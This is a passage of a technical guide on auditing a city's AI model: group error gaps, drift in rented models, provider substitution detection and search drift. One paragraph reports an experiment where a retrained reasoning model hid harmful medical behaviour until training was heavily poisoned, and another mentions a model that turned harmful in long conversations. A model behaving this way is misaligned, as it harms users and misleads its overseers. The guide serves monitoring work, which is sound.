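|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 10% | 15% | 5% | 6% |
| Spanish | 40% | 15% | 5% | 9% |

The 3-point gap comes entirely from the mix of topics. Spanish speakers still receive more false answers, so staff should publish both the overall gap and the gap within each topic. The fix here is to improve the rent assistance pages, since better Spanish would not reduce the errors.

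Staff should also compare refusals and completeness. Suppose 6% of all replies are false in both languages, but the assistant declines 9% of questions in English and 19% in Spanish. Comparing only false answers would show no gap, even though Spanish speakers get a usable answer less often. Zhao and colleagues similarly note that a system that refused every question would have no bias on their own measure.

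The grader can also create an apparent gap between languages where none exists. Suppose 6% of answers are false in both English and Spanish, and the grader catches 80% of the false answers in each language. If it passes 95% of correct English answers but only 90% of correct Spanish ones, it will flag 9.5% of all English answers and 14.2% of all Spanish ones. Staff therefore need to measure the grader's sensitivity and specificity separately for each language.

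### Election answers in English and Spanish

*Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), a report from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, found a large language gap in chatbots' answers about elections. In June 2026, the researchers collected 2,400 answers by asking six chatbots 20 questions about each of ten US states, in English and Spanish, with web search enabled. Fifteen of the 20 were ordinary voters' questions, and five contained a false or misleading claim.

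The researchers used official sources to compile complete answers to the ordinary questions. They then used a language model to flag possible errors and omissions, and seven analysts made the final judgements.

| Answers to ordinary questions | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate and complete | 71% | 55% |
| Outdated or inaccurate | 12% | 18% |

Most of the 16-point gap came from omissions. The Spanish answers were at least as long as the English ones, but they more often left out a deadline, an accepted form of identification or the option of a provisional ballot. Literal translation also caused errors, such as confusing polling places with county election offices. Only 42% of the Spanish answers about whether people could vote by mail were accurate and complete, 35 points below the English figure.

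de la Fuente and colleagues asked each question once, so they cannot tell whether any one poor Spanish answer was due to the language or to ordinary variation. The overall gap is more reliable because it compares 900 answers in each language. Those answers are not independent, since several chatbots can miss the same change in the law. But even if the six answers to each question counted as a single observation, the margin of error would be about 11 points.

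The results for individual chatbots are less certain. Meta's Muse Spark fell from 61% to 38%, a gap too large to dismiss as chance. GPT-5.5 fell from 89% to 82%, which could be due to chance. With 150 questions in each language, the margin of error for that 7-point difference is about 8 points if the two sets are treated as independent samples. Analysing the answers as pairs might narrow the margin.

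The gap almost disappeared when the question contained a misleading claim. The chatbots refuted the claim in 91% of their English answers and 89% of their Spanish ones. The city therefore cannot assume that a small gap on one kind of question means a small gap on another.

Some of the difference may come from the search. For ordinary questions, only about a third of the answers without citations were complete, and in Spanish, fewer than one in ten were. The researchers suspect that the chatbots often had not searched in these cases. The city could use its own assistant's log to compare how often questions in each language trigger a search and how often that search finds the right page.

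The study uses translated questions as a matched-pair test of language, but real Spanish-speaking voters may ask different ones. The researchers also chose states where election rules had recently changed or were in dispute, and tested five of the six chatbots through developer connections instead of the public apps. The exact rates may therefore differ from what voters saw. In October, after the study, OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) announced that ChatGPT now had voting information from the nonprofit Democracy Works "across languages". Only a new test would show whether this has narrowed the gap.

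### Getting enough answers from a small group

To detect a difference between error rates of 6% and 9%, the city needs about 1,200 answers to each group, by the formula it uses to compare two periods. If Spanish speakers send 5% of the questions, a random sample would need about 24,000 answers (1,200 ÷ 0.05) to include 1,200 to Spanish speakers. That is more than the assistant gives in a week, and about 22,800 of the answers would be to other residents.

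Staff should instead oversample the smaller group. They could mark 1,200 Spanish answers and 1,200 others, which is a tenth of the work. About 1,000 questions a week arrive in Spanish, so collecting 1,200 Spanish answers would take just over eight days. If staff want the result within a week, they can mark about 850 Spanish answers and 3,000 others, which gives roughly the same chance of detecting the gap. To calculate an overall error rate from either sample, they would have to weight each group by its share of traffic.

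Oversampling works only if staff can identify the group before they choose the answers. They can do this for language but not for most disabilities, which is one reason matched pairs remain useful.

Comparing many groups also produces false alarms. If staff make 20 comparisons and no real gaps exist, they can expect about one to look significant at the 5% level. They should check any surprising gap on a new sample before they act on it.

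### When the correct answer depends on the group

Identical answers are sometimes wrong. Disabled residents do not pay for a second parking permit, so an assistant that quotes everyone the same fee gives them the wrong answer. Before staff run each matched pair, they need to decide what should differ between the two answers.

| Question | Sign added | What should change |
|---|---|---|
| What help is there with rent? | A different first name | Nothing |
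| When does the library open? | "I'm Muslim" | Nothing |
| What does a second permit cost? | "I'm disabled" | The answer should apply the exemption |
| When is the rent assistance deadline? | "I'm 70" | The answer should give the deadline for people over 65 |
| How do I renew a permit? | The question is in Spanish | The language and any translated form, but not the facts |

Staff should report the two kinds of pair separately, because a combined score could hide failures on one kind. For example, an assistant that ignored every mention of identity would pass all the pairs whose answers should match and fail the ones about disability and age.

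Equal numbers are not always the right target either. Zhao and colleagues expected their models to choose men and women equally often because they had written questions with two equally good answers, and they point out that this is not a general requirement. If residents ask who has served as mayor, the answer should list the actual mayors, even if most were men.

Personalisation is harder to judge. Eloundou and colleagues found that a model might recommend an Asian restaurant to someone with an Asian-sounding name. They accept that tailoring answers to a user's likely background could sometimes be useful, but a name is weak evidence of what someone wants. A city assistant has less reason to guess, because the city's rules usually depend on facts that residents can state.

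The assistant often doesn't need to know the resident's group. If someone asks about the rent assistance deadline without giving an age, it can give both deadlines and explain who each one applies to. Staff can add a third question to the test that gives no sign of age, and check that the answer includes both dates.

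## Detecting changes in the underlying model

The city rents its language model, so every error rate and gap between groups that staff measure describes the assistant with the model it used that week. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, distinguishes two ways a rented model can change. In version drift, the provider keeps the same model but changes how it is delivered, for example with new hardware, a new safety filter or different default settings. In product drift, the provider replaces or withdraws the model behind the name.

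Providers can change the filters around a model or replace the model itself, and both happened in 2026. On July 1, Anthropic redeployed its Fable 5 model with a new safety filter but the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training). On October 8, Google began sending requests for gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash. The old name still worked. Google announced the switch in a changelog, but a customer who looked only at the model's responses would have missed the announcement.

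Staff can rarely tell from the answers alone which kind of drift has occurred. To separate a change in the model from a change in the city's documents, they replay 200 complete prompts from the log, including the saved passages, so neither the index nor the retriever can change the answers.

### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

In a well-known early comparison from 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou gave the same tasks to the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and reported large changes in how the models handled mathematics, code and sensitive questions. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) points out that these were openly different versions, so the comparison did not show a model changing under a fixed name.

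Critics also objected that some of the changes were in format, not ability. The code test failed any answer that did not run exactly as written, and GPT-4's June version often put formatting marks around code that was otherwise usable. The city could make the same mistake if its software looks for "$75" and a new model writes "75 dollars". The score would fall even though residents get the right fee. Staff should therefore read some of the changed answers before concluding that the model has become worse.

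*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that the 2023 study measured ordinary variation and found that outputs from the same version disagreed with each other 2.8% of the time in one case and 7.0% in another.

### Repeating the same questions

The simplest test uses only the model's answers. For example, staff could send the 200 saved prompts twice on March 1 and twice on June 1, then check whether each pair of answers gives the same facts.

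| Answers compared | Prompts with different facts |
|---|---|
| March 1, first run and second run | 16 (8%) |
| June 1, first run and second run | 18 (9%) |
| March 1 and June 1, first runs | 34 (17%) |

Ordinary variation would account for about 17 of the 34 differences between the dates. The other 17 are too many to be chance, so the model has probably changed. Without the same-day repeats, staff might have attributed all 34 to a change in the model.

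The baseline has to come from the same model, because some models' answers vary far more than others'. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) compared models' choices when identical prompts about moral dilemmas were sent days or weeks apart. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answer 98.8% of the time after two weeks, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so 97.5% of the time after four. GPT-5.6 Luna gave the same answer only 85.6% of the time after 3 to 14 days.

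Luna's low figure looks like ordinary variation. Its answers matched its earlier ones no more often after about three days than after two weeks, and changes in opposite directions almost cancelled out, so its average position on the dilemmas hardly moved. Staff should likewise count the answers that went from right to wrong and those that went from wrong to right, because a model can change many answers and keep the same error rate.

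A baseline is still needed when the temperature is set to zero. In *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, Nicholson (2026) repeated identical prompts at that setting and found that the number of different outputs from GPT-4o mini was 24% of the number of runs. This is weak evidence that the facts in the answers change, because Nicholson counted any change of wording and described the models inconsistently.

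Repeating the questions is cheap enough to do weekly. If each prompt has 3,000 tokens and each answer 150, one run of the 200 prompts costs about $2 at the prices Chauvin and colleagues give for GPT-4.1. Marking the answers takes much more work than running the prompts.

### Comparing two samples of answers

A statistical test can compare answers without anyone marking them. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) collect several answers to each prompt from two sources, such as the same service in March and June. The null hypothesis is that both samples come from the same distribution, meaning that each possible answer to each prompt is as likely in June as in March.

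The test uses a kernel, a rule that scores how similar two answers are. The most effective kernel that Gao and colleagues tried counts the positions at which both answers have the same token. Suppose staff collect two answers about the permit fee in March and two in June. The table shows two possible results for June, with each word or price counted as one token for simplicity.

| Sample | First answer | Second answer |
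|---|---|---|
| March | The fee is $75 | The cost is $75 |
| June, with new wording | You must pay $75 | You will pay $75 |
| June, with the wrong fee | The fee is $60 | The cost is $60 |

The distance between March and June is:

distance = average similarity within March + average similarity within June − 2 × average similarity between them

The two March answers match at three positions, and so do the two reworded June answers. A March answer and a reworded June answer match only at "$75", so the distance is 3 + 3 − 2 × 1 = 4. With the wrong fee, the answers from the two months match at 2.5 positions on average, so the distance is 3 + 3 − 2 × 2.5 = 1. The distance for the harmless rewording is therefore four times the distance for the error that would mislead residents.

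To judge whether a distance could be due to chance, software repeatedly shuffles the answers between the two samples and recalculates the distance each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a distance at least as large as the real one, the tester rejects the null hypothesis. Four answers are far too few for this test, because they can form two pairs in only three ways, so about a third of the shuffles reproduce the original pairs.

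Gao and colleagues used an average of 10 answers to each of 25 prompts. They altered open models by storing the weights less precisely, which makes a model cheaper to run, or by adding a watermark, a hidden pattern in the choice of words. At a false alarm rate of 5%, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4%. It detected the smallest loss of precision much less often. It almost always detected a swap to a different model, but caught only about three quarters of swaps between some closely related Llama models.

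"Model Equality Testing: Which Model Is This API Serving?" reports tests of 31 services that nine companies offered for Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven produced outputs that differed from those of the weights Meta had published. Each test cost less than $1. One company's version of a Llama model differed from Meta's about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did.

A customer who rents a closed model has no published weights to compare it with. The city must therefore save its first sample of answers before the model changes, because it can't collect the old model's answers afterward.

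### Tracking log-probabilities

The text of an answer shows only which tokens the model produced. Some services also return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model assigned to the most likely tokens. These can reveal a change in the model too small to alter the text.

Chauvin and colleagues send the model the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply and record the log-probabilities. They repeat this 10 times in each period and average the values for each token. If the averages for three tokens were −0.7, −1.2 and −2.5 in March and −0.8, −1.1 and −2.9 in June, the absolute differences would be 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4, and the test score would be their average, 0.2. To check whether chance could produce a score that large, they repeatedly shuffle the samples between the two periods and recompute the score.

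To compare methods, the researchers made 290 altered versions of five small open models by retraining them slightly, removing some weights or adding random noise. Log-probability tracking had an AUROC of 91.5% for telling changed models from unchanged ones, where guessing gives 50%. Repeating 100 algebra questions from a standard benchmark reached 87.8%, and model equality testing reached 67.0%. Log-probability tracking could detect a single step of retraining, but it was less reliable with a common retraining method that adjusts the weights only slightly.

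The researchers also monitored 189 live services every hour for more than four months. They recorded 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per service per year. None was in the 19 OpenAI services. Four providers that the researchers contacted about earlier suspected changes either did not reply or would not give details, so the false alarm rate in live use is unknown. To keep it low, the researchers required a score at least 12 standard deviations above the recent average, because hourly tests with a 5% false alarm rate would have produced about 440 false alarms per service per year.

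Few customers can use this method, because only 23% of the services that responded on OpenRouter, a marketplace for language models, returned log-probabilities. The method can also miss changes that do not show in a one-token reply, such as a change in how soon the model tends to end its answers.

### Watching for broken ties

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) get similar sensitivity from the text alone in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*. They look for "border inputs", very short prompts whose two most likely first tokens are almost tied. Even at a temperature of zero, ordinary variation makes the model output different tokens on different runs. A slight change to the model can break the tie, after which it nearly always outputs the same token.

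1. The tester sends many short prompts three times each at a temperature of zero and keeps those that produce more than one first token.
2. The tester chooses five of these and sends each one 50 times to record how often each token appears.
3. At each later check, the tester sends the five prompts three times each and compares the tokens with the earlier record.

If a prompt's two tokens are equally likely, three replies will be identical by chance a quarter of the time. The chance that all five prompts give three identical replies is about one in a thousand.

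On a similar set of altered models, this method had an AUROC of 90%, and hourly checks would cost $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. At the same cost, the best of the other text-only methods tested reached only 61%. A version of model equality testing reached 88% but cost $67 a year.

The researchers found border inputs for 78% of 131 live services. In an earlier trial, they monitored 53 services for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. One matched a public announcement by the hosting company Together AI, which had begun sending requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different one with 14 billion. The other seven were not directly confirmed, so this trial does not give a false alarm rate either. The method can also fail with models that reason before answering, because some providers hide the reasoning, including the first token.

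### When only some requests go to another model

A change may affect only part of the traffic. Chauvin and colleagues cite faults in Anthropic's infrastructure in 2025 that degraded 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak and went undetected for weeks. If a fault affected the same share of requests to the city's model, about 32 of the 200 saved prompts would run into it, and many of those might still get correct answers.

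*API-TAIL* (2026), a paper from TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test to detect providers that secretly send some requests to a cheaper model. The tester runs the advertised model locally and calculates how surprising each returned answer would be if that model had written it. Legitimate differences in settings tend to shift all the scores together, so the software first adjusts for a shared shift. It then counts the answers that remain highly unusual and compares that number with the counts from 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

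With 200 requests, the test raised false alarms at most 6.9% of the time on each of 26 honest services. When a tenth of the answers came from another model, it detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It never detected the substitution in one setting, where the substitute was the previous release in the same model family, served from its developer's own platform. It detected the same release 69% of the time when another provider served it. An adapted version of model equality testing, with its threshold set to allow for the same legitimate differences, detected none of the 10% substitutions in the settings where the company tried it. Although the company designed the test that performed better, the result shows that a method can lose most of its power when testers stop treating every legitimate difference as an alarm.

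The table compares the methods. Annual costs are for hourly requests at GPT-4.1's prices.

| Method | What the tester needs | Detection | False alarms | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated benchmark questions | Answers | AUROC 87.8% | Depend on the threshold | $332 a year |
| Model equality testing | Answers | AUROC 67.0%; median detection rate 77.4% in its designers' own tests | 5% in those tests | $146 a year, or under $1 for one test |
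| Log-probability tracking | Log-probabilities | AUROC 91.5% | Depend on the threshold; unknown in live use | $0.14 a year |
| Border inputs | Answers at temperature zero | AUROC 90% | Depend on the threshold; unknown in live use | $2.20 a year |
| *API-TAIL* | Answers and the model's weights | At least 69% in 13 of 16 settings | At most 6.9% | Under $0.16 and a few minutes of computing for one test |

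The city can't use *API-TAIL* with a closed model. Border inputs are its best choice for frequent checks, if the provider allows a temperature of zero and shows the first token. The city can then rerun its saved prompts to see how a detected change affects the answers.

### Harmless changes and missed ones

The most sensitive tests will detect many changes that residents would never notice. A new server, for example, can shift the log-probabilities slightly without changing any fee or deadline in the answers. Even larger statistical differences are only a rough guide to quality. When Gao and colleagues compared services on a coding test, the distance between two sets of answers explained about 39% of the variation in their accuracy gap. A detected change therefore doesn't show that the assistant has become worse, but it is a reason to rerun the saved prompts and mark the answers.

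Marking the answers to saved prompts may still miss a small change. Suppose an assistant gives 20,000 answers a week and a new model raises its error rate from 6% to 7%, adding 200 wrong answers a week. Staff run the 200 saved prompts five times with each model. If the difference in error rate varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × 15 ÷ √200 = 2.1 points. Staff would detect a one-point rise only about one time in six.

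A serious change may also affect very few questions. If a new model mishandles a type of question that makes up 1% of traffic, a random sample of 200 prompts will include two such questions on average, and none 13% of the time. Two new errors would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. Staff can improve their chances of detecting the change by adding prompts on rent assistance and exemptions, where mistakes do the most harm, and by reporting results by topic.

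Kaplan's instrument, published in October 2026, tests for drift in a model's "disposition", such as whether it refuses harmful requests or accepts being stopped. To address the problem of missed changes, it reports the smallest change it can reliably detect and, when it detects nothing, how large a change could still be hidden. The instrument must first find no difference between two samples from the same model. Kaplan then retrained two small open models on medical advice, varying the share of harmful advice from none to all, to see how the instrument responded to changes of known strength.

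The instrument reliably detected shifts of a few percentage points. Most of the noise came from variation in the model, not from the grader, so adding questions improved precision more than a better grader would have. In a preliminary run, the overall score across seven kinds of behaviour did not change, although some of the individual behaviours had clearly shifted.

One of the models could reason before answering. With reasoning on, its answers looked normal until 90% of the medical advice in its training was harmful, whereas with reasoning off, its behaviour worsened steadily as the harmful share rose. Kaplan caused these changes deliberately, so the experiment does not show how often a provider's update has such an effect. But it does mean the city should test with the same reasoning setting that residents get, and test again if it turns reasoning down to save money.

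City staff can start reporting how large a change their tests could have missed, which doesn't require building a new test. "We found no change, but could have missed a rise of up to two points" is much more informative than "the model is stable".

### What a fixed model name guarantees

Many providers let users call a model by an alias, which refers to whichever version the provider currently chooses, or by a pinned name, which is supposed to refer to one fixed version. Kaplan cites a study by Kirgis and colleagues that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, using an alias. By the second test, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Pinning a version protects against that kind of update.

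Pinning a model version does not protect against every change. Facchini examined the public documents of six companies and found that four offered pinned names. Only Anthropic promised without restrictions that the model itself would stay the same, but that promise excludes infrastructure, routing, safety filters and default settings. According to OpenAI's documents, the company changes its infrastructure a few times a year, which can alter the output of an unchanged model.

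Huang reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6's tendency to favour the option printed first shifted over seven weeks in 2026, although the model's identifier stayed the same. The shift was about 0.09, on a scale where 1 is the strongest possible preference. The estimate is only suggestive because it rests on 11 groups of matched questions, and Huang presents it as descriptive. Facchini's evidence is stronger because it comes from thousands of repeated calls.

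### A fairness audit repeated over 13 months

Facchini asked language models to act as investors. Each prompt described a start-up and its founder, and the model decided whether to invest and how much, in euros. The start-up stayed the same while the founder's name, pronouns and university varied. The names suggested six origins, and the universities were either elite (Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua) or less prestigious ones in the same three countries. This gave 216 combinations, and each model judged every combination 25 times, for a total of 5,400 calls per model.

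The first round, in September 2025, tested models from OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Mistral. Facchini repeated the test in September 2026, with a Claude model added, and again five weeks later. The last round also used five new start-ups, which brought the total to 248,400 calls.

The preference for elite universities persisted in all 16 runs with the original start-up, across five providers. In the final round, it was statistically clear in 33 of 36 combinations of model and start-up, and the three exceptions all came from GPT-5.6 Sol. Female founders also received more money on average in all 16 runs. The university preference served as a large, stable effect whose size an auditor could track. Facchini does not argue that it is unfair, since a degree may carry information about a founder.

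Of the four original models, only GPT-4.1 was still available under its 2025 name a year later. The table shows how its preferences changed. Each figure is the difference in average investment divided by the standard deviation of the amounts, so 0.2 is conventionally a small effect.

| Comparison | September 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite over other university | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
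| Female over male founder | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| French over white American name | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Chinese over US university | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
| British over US university | −0.14 | −0.03 | −0.05 |

The preference for elite universities shrank by about a fifth, from roughly €17,000 to €13,000. The preference for French names disappeared, and the penalties for Chinese and British universities shrank by 60% and 79%. The prompts were identical, so their wording cannot explain the changes. In the five-week repeat, which serves as a baseline, the preference for elite universities hardly changed.

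The evidence is good for a change in the overall pattern but weaker for any single effect. A joint test of nine effects gave a result that would occur by chance about one time in 200. When Facchini treated the 36 names as the independent units and corrected for testing several effects, no individual change remained significant. The 2025 records don't include the model name that the service returned, so GPT-4.1 is identified only by the code that made the calls. The results can't show whether OpenAI changed the model itself or how it delivered the model.

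Claude Fable 5.1's preference for elite universities rose from 0.71 to 0.88 in five weeks, although the model's name stayed the same. Facchini repeated the test only once, so the rise may be an unusually large case of ordinary variation. GPT-5.6 Sol's preference halved from 0.34 to 0.17, but it had also moved from 0.27 to 0.42 between the two halves of a single run, and Facchini attributes the change to instability rather than drift.

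Product drift produced the most misleading result. Among the founders that DeepSeek's 2025 model funded, those from elite universities received about €30,000 more than the others. With its successor, that gap fell to about €9,000, but the gap in how often the two groups were funded grew from 7 to 33 percentage points in favor of founders from elite universities. An auditor who kept measuring only the amounts would have concluded that the preference for elite universities had weakened. In the city's case, a new model might close the gap in false answers between English and Spanish by declining more Spanish questions.

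Facchini tested the models without retrieval, so the study cannot show how much the group gaps in a retrieval-based assistant would change. Retrieved passages can reduce a model's bias or add to it. The city would have to rerun its own matched pairs on the new model, first with the saved passages and then through the full assistant.

The time available for this depends on the provider. The table compares each provider's documented minimum notice for withdrawing a generally available model with the notice it gave for a model in the study.

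| Company | Stated minimum | Notice given |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months for GPT-4.1 |
| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months for Mistral Large 2411 |
| Google | None for stable versions | 3.5 months for Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| Together AI, DeepSeek's host | 2 to 3 weeks, or 3 days for a redirect | Only a removal date for DeepSeek V3.1 |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Model still in service |

OpenAI and Mistral gave half the notice in their own policies, although OpenAI's allowed a shorter period for safety or compliance reasons. None of the standard contracts guaranteed a stable model or notice of changes to a particular model. Large customers may negotiate better terms, and the city could ask for a notice period in its contract.

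A notice period helps only with product drift. Providers usually give a date for replacing or withdrawing a model, but Facchini found that they rarely date changes in delivery. OpenAI's documents, for example, do not show whether one of its infrastructure changes fell between the two tests of GPT-4.1. The city's own tests may be its only warning of such a change.

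## Detecting changes in documents, search and users' questions

If the model's answers to the 200 saved prompts stay the same from March to June but residents get more false answers, the model is probably not the cause. Staff should then check for changes in the city's documents, its search and the questions residents ask. Each kind of change shows up differently in the logs.

| Change | Sign in the logs | What staff can measure |
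|---|---|---|
| A page goes out of date | Answers rely on a page that editors last checked before the rule changed | Share of answers that use such pages |
| A page disappears | A probe question no longer retrieves the page it needs | Recall on the probe set, and the number of pages in the index |
| New way of cutting passages | The number of passages jumps overnight but the number of pages does not | Overlap between the pages retrieved before and after |
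| New embedding model | Similarity scores shift for every question at once | Overlap between the top results before and after |
| New reranker | The search finds the same candidates but different ones reach the prompt | Overlap before the reranking step and after it |
| Live web results change | The same question leads to new web addresses | Overlap between addresses on the same day and a month apart |
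| Machine-written pages enter the collection | Unfamiliar sites appear among the sources | Share of sources that a detector flags |
| Residents ask about new topics | More questions have no good match in the index | Share with no good match, and distance between two months' questions |

### Pages older than their rules

To find out-of-date pages, staff should compare the date when editors last confirmed a page with the date when the rule behind it last changed. If the rule changed later, the page is out of date. The city's table of official fees and deadlines already contains the rule dates. A page's age is a poor guide because five-year-old library rules may still be correct, while a four-month-old parking page is wrong if the council raised the fee last month.

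Staff can then count the answers that used a stale page. If 600 of the week's 20,000 answers did, the share is 3%. This count gives more weight to pages that residents ask about often. Each page needs a separate "last confirmed" date for this, because correcting a spelling mistake also updates the "last edited" date.

Publication dates are scarce on the open web. Pew Research Center, a US research organisation, found one in the code of only 10% to 15% of the pages it sampled.

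The harm from an outdated document varies by subject. When Ahmed and colleagues told models to follow one, it overturned up to 91% of a model's correct answers about medicine, but 17% to 35% of those about software. The models followed an up-to-date document in at least 97% of trials. For searches that returned one current document and two outdated ones, the researchers also tried a reranker that favours recent documents. With accurate dates, it reduced the share of overturned answers by 4.6 to 10 percentage points. Without dates it made little difference, and wrong dates could push the outdated documents to the top.

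Deleted pages are easier to detect, but a deletion doesn't always matter. *Still Fresh?* (Kuissi, Subrahmanyan and colleagues, 2026) used 203 questions about LangChain, a software library for building applications on language models, to compare documentation from October 2024 and October 2025. LangChain's own collection shrank by 67%, but 202 of the questions could still be answered, largely because other projects' documentation now covered the same material.

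That result is less reassuring than it looks because the researchers checked whether the documents still supported the key facts in the original answers, not whether those facts were still true. By that standard, the question about the second permit would count as answerable if the $60 fee had moved from the parking page to another page.

### Comparing search results

*Standardized Tolerance for Adaptive Reuse and Repair* (2026) points out that a new embedding model can change the stored embedding of every passage even when the documents stay the same. *Drift-Adapter* (Vejendla, 2025) postpones the re-indexing that a new model requires by converting each new question's embedding to the old model's format, and keeps 95% to 99% of the recall of a full rebuild. The lost 1% to 5% could include the page with the rent assistance deadline, so staff should test this shortcut as they would any other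 change.

To see how much a change alters the results, staff send the probe questions to both versions of the search. They should use the rewritten queries saved in the log, so that the rewriting step doesn't add differences of its own. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2024) compares embedding models with a measure called the Jaccard coefficient:

overlap = passages that both searches return ÷ all the different passages that either returns

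Here are the top five results for the question about a second permit.

| Old embedding model | New embedding model |
|---|---|
| Current fee | Current fee |
| How to renew | How to renew |
| Parking zones | Parking zones |
| Exemption for disabled residents | Visitors' permits |
| Last year's press release | Parking fines |

The searches return seven different passages in total and share three of them, so the overlap is 3 ÷ 7 = 43%. Overlap falls by the same amount whether the search loses the old press release, which is an improvement, or the exemption, which is a fault. Two useful searches can also have little overlap. In *SciRet* (2026), the top ten results of a keyword search and an embedding search had an average overlap of 0.213, or three to four shared documents. Staff can use low overlap to decide which questions to look at first, then use recall at k to check whether the search still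 finds the passages each answer needs.

When the method of cutting documents into passages changes, staff should compare the pages found instead of the passages, then check that the right part of each page reaches the prompt. Few new passages will be identical to old ones, so the overlap between passages could be close to zero even if the search finds the same pages. The number of passages can also change; *SciRet* got between 500 and 629 by cutting one collection in four ways. If staff have little time, they should test a new embedding model more thoroughly than a new cutting method. *Chunk Twice, Embed Once* (2025), a study of chemistry texts, found larger differences between embedding models than between cutting methods.

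An average can hide these effects. *Upgrade the Retriever First* (2026) tested using a language model to enrich each passage before indexing. On questions about scientific papers, the search then found more of the evidence for 168 questions, less for 106 and the same amount for 677. Answer scores rose by 18.9 points in the first group and fell by 16.3 in the second, but the overall average rose by only about 1.4 points. The city should therefore list the probe questions that lost a passage they need, even when average recall is steady.

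Average recall is still useful for deciding whether to release a change. *Re:CAP* (2026), an auditing method for live systems, runs the same questions before and after any change to the index, embedding model or ranking. Recall varied by 0.47% between identical runs, so the method treats a fall of at least 5 percentage points as real. The city would need to measure how much recall varies in its own system before choosing a threshold.

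### Why the questions must stay the same

Search scores can swing widely when the questions change along with the documents. LongEval, an annual comparison of search systems, tests each one on a series of later snapshots without retraining it. *LongEval at CLEF 2025* (Cancellieri, El-Ebshihy and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the web search task, the best system's nDCG for the top ten results fell by a third, from 0.546 in March 2023 to 0.368 in August. A plain keyword search fell by only a tenth, from 0.282 to 0.254. But in the scientific search task, one keyword system's score nearly tripled, from 0.102 in November 2024 to 0.292 in January 2025.

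Each of those snapshots had different documents and different questions, so the scores can't show whether the search got worse or the questions got harder. Comparisons between systems were more reliable. The web search systems' rankings in March and August were very similar, with a correlation of 0.89.

In the 2026 edition, the baseline keyword search lost 48% of its score between spring and autumn 2025. Wu and Yang (2026) reduced the loss to 37% in *Submitted and Diagnostic Analysis of Full-Text Temporal Retrieval for LongEval-Sci* by searching the full text of papers and taking publication dates into account. They had to use publication dates because the fields for later updates were mostly empty or unreliable.

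### Machine-written pages

By August 2026, about 24% of web pages contained text that a language model had written or edited, according to *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 5.1 million pages and corrected for the detectors' mistakes. The share was much lower on government sites, and Pew Research Center's *how much of the internet is written with ai* (2026) puts it at about 1% for .gov addresses. An assistant that searches only the city's pages is therefore less exposed to this text than one that searches the web, unless city departments start drafting their pages with a language model.

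Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, tested what happens as machine-written pages accumulate. For each of 1,000 questions, they found ten web pages, then gradually added as many as 20 more that a small model had written by combining the originals. They measured the machine-written share of all the pages, of the top ten results and of the sources cited in answers.

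| Ranking method | Share of all pages | Share of top ten | Share of citations | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword | 0% | 0% | 0% | 68.2% |
| Keyword | 50% | 68.1% | 76.8% | 69.1% |
| Keyword | 67% | 81.0% | 87.0% | 67.7% |
| Language model | 0% | 0% | 0% | 68.4% |
| Language model | 50% | 76.0% | 78.5% | 70.9% |
| Language model | 67% | 80.0% | 81.7% | 70.2% |

The sources changed almost completely while accuracy stayed nearly the same, so a team that tracked only its error rate would have missed the change. Accuracy stayed steady partly because the added pages contained the right answer more often than the original pages did (67% against 52%). But copies of one mistaken page can look like several sources that agree.

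In a second experiment, the added pages contained deliberate errors. They filled up to 24% of the top ten places in the keyword search, but less than 0.1% when the language model ranked the results. The answers rarely cited these pages, though accuracy with keyword search fell from 68.2% to 65.6%. The same small model wrote the pages, ranked them and answered the questions, so results may differ with other combinations of models.

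Commercial search engines may also filter such pages better than these rankers did. Graphite, a search-marketing firm, found that language models had written 12% of the articles in Google's results in May 2024. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) cites 14% from the firm's follow-up survey.

Web-searching assistants differ widely in how often they cite text that appears machine-written. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to four assistants and ran the cited pages through a detector of machine-written text. It flagged 27.8% of Copilot's sources, 14.7% of Gemini's, 9.4% of Perplexity's and 7.3% of ChatGPT's. The overall figure was 16%. The detector had missed about 31% of articles from sites known for machine-written text. If it missed the same share here and raised no false alarms, the true overall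 figure would be about 23% (16 ÷ 0.69).

A machine-written page can be accurate, so none of these percentages is an error rate. For an assistant that searches the web, a rise in the share of pages flagged as machine-written is a reason to check more of its answers against official records.

### New topics among residents

If a new housing benefit starts in July, residents will ask about it before the city has a page that explains it, and their questions will have no good match in the index. Staff can choose a similarity score below which the retrieved passages usually don't contain enough to answer the question, then track the share of questions whose best passage scores below it. A rise from 4% in June to 9% in July would suggest a missing page. Staff need to reset the threshold whenever they change the embedding model, because the new model's scores may run higher or lower.

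A rise in the share of questions the assistant declines to answer can be another sign of new topics. *Deepchecks* (2026), a paper about a commercial testing product, treats such a rise as a likely sign that the data have shifted. But a stricter prompt or a failed index update would also raise the share.
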